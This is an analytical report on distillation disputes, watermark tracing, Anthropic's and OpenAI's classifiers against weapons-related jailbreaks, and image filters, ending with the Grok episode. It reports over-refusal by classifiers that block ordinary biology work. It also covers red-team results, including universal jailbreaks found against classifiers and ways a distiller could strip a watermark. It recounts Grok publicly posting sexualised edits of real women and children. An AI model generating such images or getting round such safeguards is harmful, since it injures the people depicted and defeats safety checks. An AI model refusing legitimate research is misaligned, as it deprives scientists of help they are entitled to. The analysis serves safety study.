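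Even then, the result would only trace the text to certain accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that log their users' exchanges. A lab could buy watermarked text this way without running any fake accounts, and might not know who had collected it.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* reports a p-value of 10^−5 when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, so mixing in other data doesn't necessarily hide the trace. A distiller could weaken the trace more by having a different model rewrite the answers before training on them, because that replaces the marked word choices. Also, much of the copied material is code, which carries less of Claude's watermark than prose does.

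The effect of further training is less clear. The best recent evidence, from *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), concerns a different kind of mark. The student model receives only the teacher's numerical scores for its answers, not the teacher's text. These scores pass on a hidden preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The mark remained detectable after continued training, though targeted removal weakened it further. This case matters because Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers, and a text watermark can't mark a bare number.

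### The evidence behind the public allegations

Public accusations have relied on evidence about accounts and traffic. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. TechInformed reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "free-riding" on US labs in a memo to Congress on February 12, 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic cited IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

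Anthropic's September report accused seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them and also named SenseTime and MiniMax.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed Kimi users' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
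| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up copied reasoning and judge outputs |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

Such evidence can show who collected the answers, and it arrives early enough for a company to block requests and close accounts. But it doesn't by itself prove that the answers were used to train a particular model. Anthropic does describe training pipelines at several of the companies, but outsiders can't check its conclusions because it hasn't published the underlying logs.

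The US government has made similar accusations. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a platform for large-scale distillation of US models, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. At least one detail in the advisory is doubtful, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

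No company is publicly known to have used a watermark as evidence in any of these disputes. Anthropic's two reports don't mention one, and the campaigns in the table took place before Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August. OpenAI announced its watermark five days after accusing Moonshot. Of the three companies, only Google could have had watermarked text in circulation early enough, and the agencies list Gemini models among those distilled. But Google hasn't said when it began watermarking text from its API.

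### The replies from Moonshot and the Chinese government

Moonshot denies the July accusation that it copied an existing model to make Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, attributed K3's gains to original architecture (Li Yutong 李宇彤, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, said K3 and Claude Fable 5 were released only 15 days apart, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record.

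Xia's timeline is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It doesn't exclude a late round of fine-tuning on them, or the use of answers from older Claude models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled US models and called the practice widespread in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Independent researchers objected that the accusers had shown no evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

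A watermark test could help settle a future dispute of this kind. Because K3 is an open-weight model, a neutral laboratory could run the test if the accuser gave it the key and the transcripts. Anthropic could use such a test because it watermarks API text by default, but OpenAI's API watermark is optional, and a company secretly copying OpenAI's model would leave it off.

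## Classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry answers

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to keep weapons advice from users, and a distilled copy of Claude lacks them. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but 86% of jailbreak prompts got past that training in one of the company's tests. In January 2025, the company published a method called Constitutional Classifiers to catch what the training misses, and a year later it published a version that uses much less compute. OpenAI has built similar monitors.

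*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the original method, concentrates on universal jailbreaks. These get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. Someone with no scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers at many stages, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They would get little help from a jailbreak that works only now and then, but a universal one would in effect give them a model with no safeguards.

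### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not help with. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would flag many harmless questions, such as those from chemistry homework.

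A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a version without refusal training, which writes requests in each category and both harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rephrases the examples and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. Anthropic adds ordinary requests from contractors as examples of what to let through. When a new danger comes up, staff can write a rule and generate examples without waiting for real cases to appear in the traffic.

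Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the server stops the answer. Judging the full text would be easier, but chat users expect to see words appear straight away.

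Each training example has only one label for the whole answer, and even a harmful answer usually begins harmlessly. At first, the training software compares the classifier's estimate after every token with that label. It then gradually switches to comparing the highest estimate so far,

max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. This matches how the classifier works in use, since a single high estimate ends the answer and nothing later can undo that. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the estimates at the ends of four successive sentences are 2%, 5%, 30% and 85%. The user sees three sentences and perhaps part of the fourth.

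### The prototype and its 3,000 hours of attacks

Anthropic first built a prototype to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited people to try to break it. The invitation went out through HackerOne, a company that runs prize programmes for finding security flaws. Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them took an active part over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten.

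A language model graded the answers by comparing them with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much relevant detail. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained successful answers to all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant answered more than six questions successfully, even across all of their reports combined.

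The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but Anthropic traced it to an error in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each part of the defence contributed. With only Claude's own training as a defence, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

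The paper uses the best participant's six out of ten to build a rough model of real misuse, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each stage of making a weapon and otherwise gets partial information. If a process had ten stages and needed full detail at every one, the attacker would get all of that detail only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). But this calculation treats the stages as independent, and a jailbreak that works at one stage is more likely to work at the next. An attacker might also fill some gaps from textbooks. The model illustrates why partial protection can be worth having, but the 0.6% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of an attacker's real chances.

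The prototype behind all of these results refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, a rate no company could impose on its customers. It showed that classifiers can be very hard to bypass when their operator is willing to refuse harmless requests.

### The version that was cheap enough to use

Anthropic then trained a second set of classifiers whose rules covered only chemical weapons. It expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

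| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No jailbreak worked on all ten questions | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
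| Extra compute | High | 23.7% |

The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled and was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The 23.7% increase in computation applies to every conversation, including those unrelated to biology or chemistry, so it is a serious expense for a company whose main cost is computing.

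People who keep trying can do better than the 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions on a public website for a week and invited anyone to try to get through eight questions. The 339 people who got through at least one spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

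Two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix a weakness once it was known. The result still shows that a determined and skilled person can get past classifiers with a 95% block rate, although the classifiers delay the attempt and provide a chance to notice it.

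### Reading the answer together with the question

The original classifiers evaluated prompts and answers separately, and they missed harmful content when they lacked its context. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's ordinary input classifier worked well for this without special training when it was given the answer too.

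This was safer but used about 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read every answer. Most of the remaining work went into reducing that extra compute.

### A cost example for two-stage screening

Suppose the accurate classifier uses three units of compute per exchange and the one that screens the traffic first uses one, which is about the ratio in Anthropic's first two-stage system. The table shows the compute needed to check 1,000 exchanges.

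| Arrangement | Screening | Careful review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier on everything | – | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Cheap classifier first, 10% go to review | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Nearly free screen first, 5.5% go to review | about 0 | 165 | about 165 |

Screening traffic with a lightweight classifier first cuts the compute needed by more than half. Screening then accounts for 77% of the remaining compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report for their system. Making the accurate classifier more efficient would save little more, so the next saving had to come from the screen. Anthropic's final system, which it calls production-grade, uses a screen that needs almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. In the example, this system needs about an eighth of the compute used with the lightweight classifier, as Anthropic also found.

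The paper's main result is a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the single exchange classifier, which itself used half again as much compute as the 2025 design. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of this reduction comes from newer, more efficient models, which is why the table shows a smaller one. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

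The accurate classifier checks only the exchanges that the screen flags, so the system misses any harmful exchange the screen lets through. If the screen flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the accurate classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests.

### Probes that read the model's activations

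The nearly free screen is a linear probe. While Claude processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses to choose the next token and then discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability,

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude has already done the expensive part. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

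A single odd word can produce a high score, so Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. Its training also gives most weight to the places where the score is highest, which helps when answers begin the same way but end differently. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared paragraph, since half of the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". With Anthropic's weighting, the probe can score that paragraph as harmless without a penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

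On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. When the probe sends an exchange to review, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These raw scores have not yet been converted to probabilities, so they can be negative. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35, or −0.25. With an illustrative threshold of zero, the answer would continue and the user would not know it had been checked.

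In Anthropic's tests, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This matters to researchers because the probe's score carries more than half the weight in the final decision.

### Results of 1,700 hours of testing

Anthropic ran further prize programmes against each stage of the new design, this time with eight questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

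| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retested | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and no universal one. Per attempt, that is the best result of the four, but the counts are small. If the production-grade system were no stronger than the 2025 design, testers would still have found one or none by luck about 15% of the time, given 14 jailbreaks in total. The case for the new approach is better when the three newer systems are taken together. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000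 attempts on them, against 13 in 695,000 on the old one, a gap that chance alone would produce only about one time in 22. (This treats attempts as independent and the testers as equally skilled, and neither is quite true.)

Prize programmes also don't attract every capable attacker. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production-grade system may have similar weaknesses that 1,736 hours of testing weren't enough to reveal.

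The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Anthropic ran the system as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that the classifiers score conversations without blocking any. The company describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38 points from the small 2025 sample as the baseline. The 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic retested it for the new paper, so the closer comparison is a drop of about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The successor clearly costs far less to run, and it is at least as secure as the original and probably more so.

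An average over all traffic also understates the refusal rate for the people most likely to be refused. If 1% of conversations were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals were in that group, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those conversations were refused.

### Why Fable 5 launched with most biology blocked

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's assessments showed that it could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. The alternative to such a broad block was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

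When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology, instead of refusing it. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". It makes false positives less harmful, since someone asking about a blood test still gets a competent answer. By using it, Anthropic also implicitly admitted that the classifier couldn't yet distinguish patients from people planning a poisoning reliably enough for this model.

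On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helps people with questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework, as well as doctors and nurses.

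Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes), but it doesn't give detection rates from before and after the change. The 85% could therefore reflect more accurate classification, less cautious blocking or both. Given the rewritten rules, greater accuracy could plausibly explain most of it, but settling the question would take published detection rates on a fixed set of dangerous requests.

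Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The boundary is hard to draw because a request for help with legitimate work could look very much like preparation for an attack. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which are made by growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

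### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but its first check tests for the subject of biology or chemistry, whereas Anthropic's tests for signs of a harmful exchange. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), several fast classifiers scan the messages in every conversation, and some of them use the model's activations. If any classifier detects the subject, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, analyses the content. It assigns the answer to a category from a list of threats, if one applies, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

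Biology is easier to recognise than bad intentions, so OpenAI's first check should miss less. But it sends every conversation about cell biology, however innocent, to the model that costs more to run. This may not matter much for a general chat service, since most people talk about other things.

In higher-risk settings, OpenAI adds another classifier that monitors the model's activations for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. When the classifier detects such signs, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

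OpenAI tested the full set of monitors on difficult cases that biologists and security experts had reviewed. Some cases came from borderline production traffic or OpenAI's investigators, and OpenAI created others to cover dangers it hadn't yet seen in use. It reports that the safety reasoner has "comparable performance to GPT-5.5". A detection rate on such cases is mainly useful for comparing successive versions of a monitor.

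The monitors back up the model's own refusals. OpenAI trains the two separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same request. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model with its safeguards in place, so its figures reflect what a user would encounter.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model alone: safe response to the most severe requests | 0.943 | 0.998 |
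| OpenAI, model alone: safe response to dual-use requests | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI, model alone: no needless refusal of harmless requests | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| SecureBio, with safeguards: refused what it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards: answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

In both tests, the newer model refused more of the dangerous requests and more of the harmless ones. SecureBio's 82.9% is the closest figure here to a detection rate for the whole system. It is much lower than OpenAI's scores for the model alone, probably because the two organisations used different requests and different criteria. SecureBio has also noted that answers which don't count as refusals vary a lot in how risky they are, so the remaining 17.1% are not all dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the best models above 90% on the same test.

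### What outside testers found

Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra before its release. They had more information than an ordinary user would have, including which safeguard had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the companies and set the criteria, and it expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind.

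SecureBio's report on the next model, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found that an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the safeguards would have protected users even if nobody had noticed the problem.

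This is good evidence for having both layers and for outside testing. With the classifiers on, the model's weakness would have been hidden, and only the classifiers would have kept those answers from users. The schedule was tight, however. SecureBio got access on October 26, received the updated variants on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

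Other companies balance the layers differently. The biology software company LatchBio found that nearly all of the refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model itself, while the other models it examined relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. Grok's refusals depended on the purpose of the task, so it would help neutralise a toxin but not redesign one. This approach obstructs researchers less than a filter that reacts to the subject, but if a jailbreak changes the model's judgement, no independent check remains to block the answer.

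### The cost to biologists and the access programmes

OpenAI's monitors restrict help with some everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's examples of dual-use help blocked for ordinary users include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing a toxin. A vaccine researcher needs this kind of help, and the request will resemble what the monitor is supposed to stop however it is worded.

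SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If one biology request in 10,000 were dangerous (a number invented for this example), about 2,200 more harmless requests would be refused for each additional dangerous one. Real users would probably have fewer harmless requests refused, since everyday health questions are easier to recognise as harmless than the questions in a biosecurity test.

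Whether 2,200 is too many depends on what the dangerous answer would have led to. Most people who ask a forbidden question have no laboratory and no plan, so refusing them prevents no harm. A very small number might be able to start an epidemic, and annoying even several thousand researchers is a small harm compared with that possibility. But refusals could also delay treatments. If a model could speed up the development of a drug and the classifier prevents it, patients wait longer, and nobody will be able to identify the refusal that caused the delay. The companies can at least roughly count their false positives, but nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

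A uniform threshold handles this badly, because the same question is routine from a virology institute and worrying from an anonymous account. Both companies therefore offer looser safeguards to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Through Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its main models for help with dual-use research, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. OpenAI also has a separate series of biology models. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes limiting access to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes extending access to vetted developers working on defences against biological threats.

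Anthropic was slower to offer its strongest models to biologists. In August 2026, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, except for the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government for its more powerful Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

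These programmes are the best answer so far to wrongful refusals, because they let a company keep a strict threshold for strangers without applying it to a known laboratory. They will work least well for people without an institution to vouch for them, such as a researcher between jobs, a student or a small company in a country where a US firm finds it hard to check credentials. Outsiders would need to know how many applicants each programme accepts and how long applicants wait to judge how much of the problem remains.

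Vetting is also weakest against the best-equipped attackers. Anthropic justifies its caution partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can apply through a real institute with qualified scientists and a plausible project, so it makes sense for OpenAI to keep monitoring approved users too, even though some honest virologists will still be affected.

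## Filters on generated images and the Grok case

Companies that run image generators use classifiers much like those that screen weapons questions, but images can cause harm much faster. A dangerous biology answer hurts people only if someone acts on it, whereas a sexualised picture of a real person can harm her as soon as others see it. In December 2025 and January 2026, the chatbot Grok produced very large numbers of such pictures on the social network X.

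### Checks on the prompt, the upload and the finished picture

Image services usually check the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the finished picture, as OpenAI does. Refusing a request at the prompt saves the computation needed to generate a picture, but the words alone can be ambiguous. A request to change what a person is wearing might come from a clothes shop or a stalker.

If the user uploads a photograph, another classifier examines it for forbidden content. An ordinary portrait passes this check even if the user plans to misuse it. For Images 2.5, OpenAI therefore lists a check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together, which is meant to catch malicious edits.

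Another classifier examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This check works however the user phrased the request, and it can catch a picture that is more harmful than the prompt suggested. But by then the company has already paid to generate it.

### Why hash matching misses new pictures

Many services also compare uploads with databases of hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Unlike the hashes in C2PA metadata, these have to stay similar when the pictures are similar, because people resize and compress the pictures they share. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial tool, the software hashes the new picture, searches an index of known material and returns each match with a distance that indicates how much the two pictures differ.

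A newly generated picture won't be in the database of known abuse images because nobody has seen it before. Loosening the matching threshold wouldn't solve this, since the software would start matching innocent pictures with a similar layout. An altered version of an innocent photo of a child won't match either, because the original was never in the database.

Hash matching becomes useful again once an analyst has identified a generated image and added its hash to a list that other services can use to block copies. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, points to such lists. Hash matching can slow the spread of a generated abuse image, but it can't stop a model from making one.

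To detect new material, companies need a classifier that analyzes the content. OpenAI runs one from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, on pictures that users upload, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Outsiders know little about how accurate these classifiers are. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counts fewer than five on the market and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests, partly because the test material is illegal to possess. OpenAI has now published a model card for its own CSAM classifier, which is an improvement.

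### How much each of OpenAI's filters catches

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many unsafe pictures the prompt check and the image check would each have caught on its own. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to provoke forbidden pictures, and an AI grader judged each resulting picture ten times. OpenAI tested both the model's standard mode and its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before drawing.

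| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe pictures that passed both | 27 | 58 |
| Share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The image check works better than the prompt check, but running both is worthwhile. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 unsafe pictures and the prompt check missed 156, but only 27 got past both. If the two checks failed independently, about 20 would have got past both, so the checks have only a slight tendency to miss the same pictures.

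A service can have a lower detection rate without being less safe. The filters caught a smaller share of unsafe images in thinking mode, but users would have been about equally safe because the model often turned a hostile request into a harmless picture, leaving far fewer unsafe ones to catch. Those that remained were probably subtler, and so harder to recognise.

The results also depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI retested Images 2.0 to compare it with Images 2.5, 1.64% of the prompts produced an unsafe image that a user would have seen, nearly double the earlier rate. The prompts or the grading had probably changed.

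Images 2.5 relies on its filters much more for sexual content than for other content. The filters blocked 89.1% of hostile sexual prompts, compared with 21.9% of hostile prompts overall. Users would have seen an unsafe picture for 0.52% of the sexual prompts, down from 2.07% with Images 2.0. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, in which case the fourfold drop would be from four pictures to one. OpenAI says that none of its differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. With one failure in 193, the true rate for such prompts could be almost 3%. Compromising pictures of real people fall into a mixed category with religious satire and jailbreak attempts, where the rate of unsafe pictures shown was 1.64%. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6.

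### How often the filters refuse harmless requests

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include a figure for how often the filters refuse acceptable requests. OpenAI did publish one for its earlier GPT-4o image generator in the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). The test used conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards.

| GPT-4o image generation | Unsafe output | Acceptable requests refused |
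|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Filters plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

Letting the chat model refuse requests as well cut unsafe output by about a third, but it more than doubled the needless refusals that OpenAI measured. Ordinary users probably had fewer requests refused than the testers, who were working close to the limits of the rules. The figures are well over a year old, and without newer ones, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the later improvement came from better judgement rather than more caution.

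Even a small error rate affects many people. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API generate more than 3 billion images a week, according to an OpenAI figure reported by The Next Web. If the filters wrongly refused one acceptable request in 1,000, that would be about 3 million refusals a week. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as OpenAI's test prompts, filters with the 1.09% failure rate of Images 2.5 would let through about 3,300 unsafe images a week.

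### What Grok allowed

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which is built into X. On December 29, 2025, X launched a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok through a short text request. They could edit photos of real people found online, and the people in the photos could not refuse. Users edited photos of women and children to undress them or show them in sexualised poses, and the Grok account posted the results publicly.

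Technical limits on classifiers don't explain the failure well. The New York Times (2026) later studied the pictures, using one AI model to find those that showed women and another to decide whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. If a newspaper could sort 525,000 pictures this way, xAI could have run a similar check before posting them. Either xAI ran no such check or it set its rules to allow most of this material.

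Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. She cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit alleging that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails". The scale of the output makes her general claim plausible, but the lawsuit's allegations are unproven.

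### Two estimates of the scale

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, made the two best-known estimates.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures examined | 525,000, from January 1–7 | A random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 |
| Method | Two AI models, with some manual checks | AI-assisted analysis |
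| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in 11 days |

CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 pictures in its sample, or 65%, as sexualised. It applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok had made and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In the sample, 101 sexualised pictures appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of about 23,300 such pictures in total.

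With a random sample of this size, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 1%. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures, which are consistent with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000. How the analysts defined "sexualised" and judged people's ages affects the estimates more than chance does. The Times' total is lower partly because it counted more narrowly, and heise online's *Analyses* describes that total as a conservative reading.

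Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Neither total therefore counts the people whom Grok undressed without their consent. Some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who had edited photos of themselves. Vergnolle overstates the finding when she writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, because the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and a picture that CCDH classed as sexualised may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. But even if half of CCDH's total were wrong, Grok would have made about 1.5 million sexualised pictures in 11 days.

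### What X changed and how it replied

X limited image generation with Grok to paying users on January 9, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. This reduced the number of people who could generate images but didn't change what Grok would generate for paying users. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

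Accounts of that second change differ. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. If the block depended on the user's location, someone in a country without such a law could still have targeted a woman in Britain.

The official record contains little evidence of how well the changes worked. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, called them "a welcome development" on January 15, but it was relaying X's statement and reported no test. The same day, CCDH checked whether X had removed the pictures already posted, rather than how well the changes worked. Of the 101 sexualised pictures of children in its sample, 29 were still on X, including an altered selfie of a schoolchild. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that pictures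 from deleted posts remained available to anyone who had their direct address.

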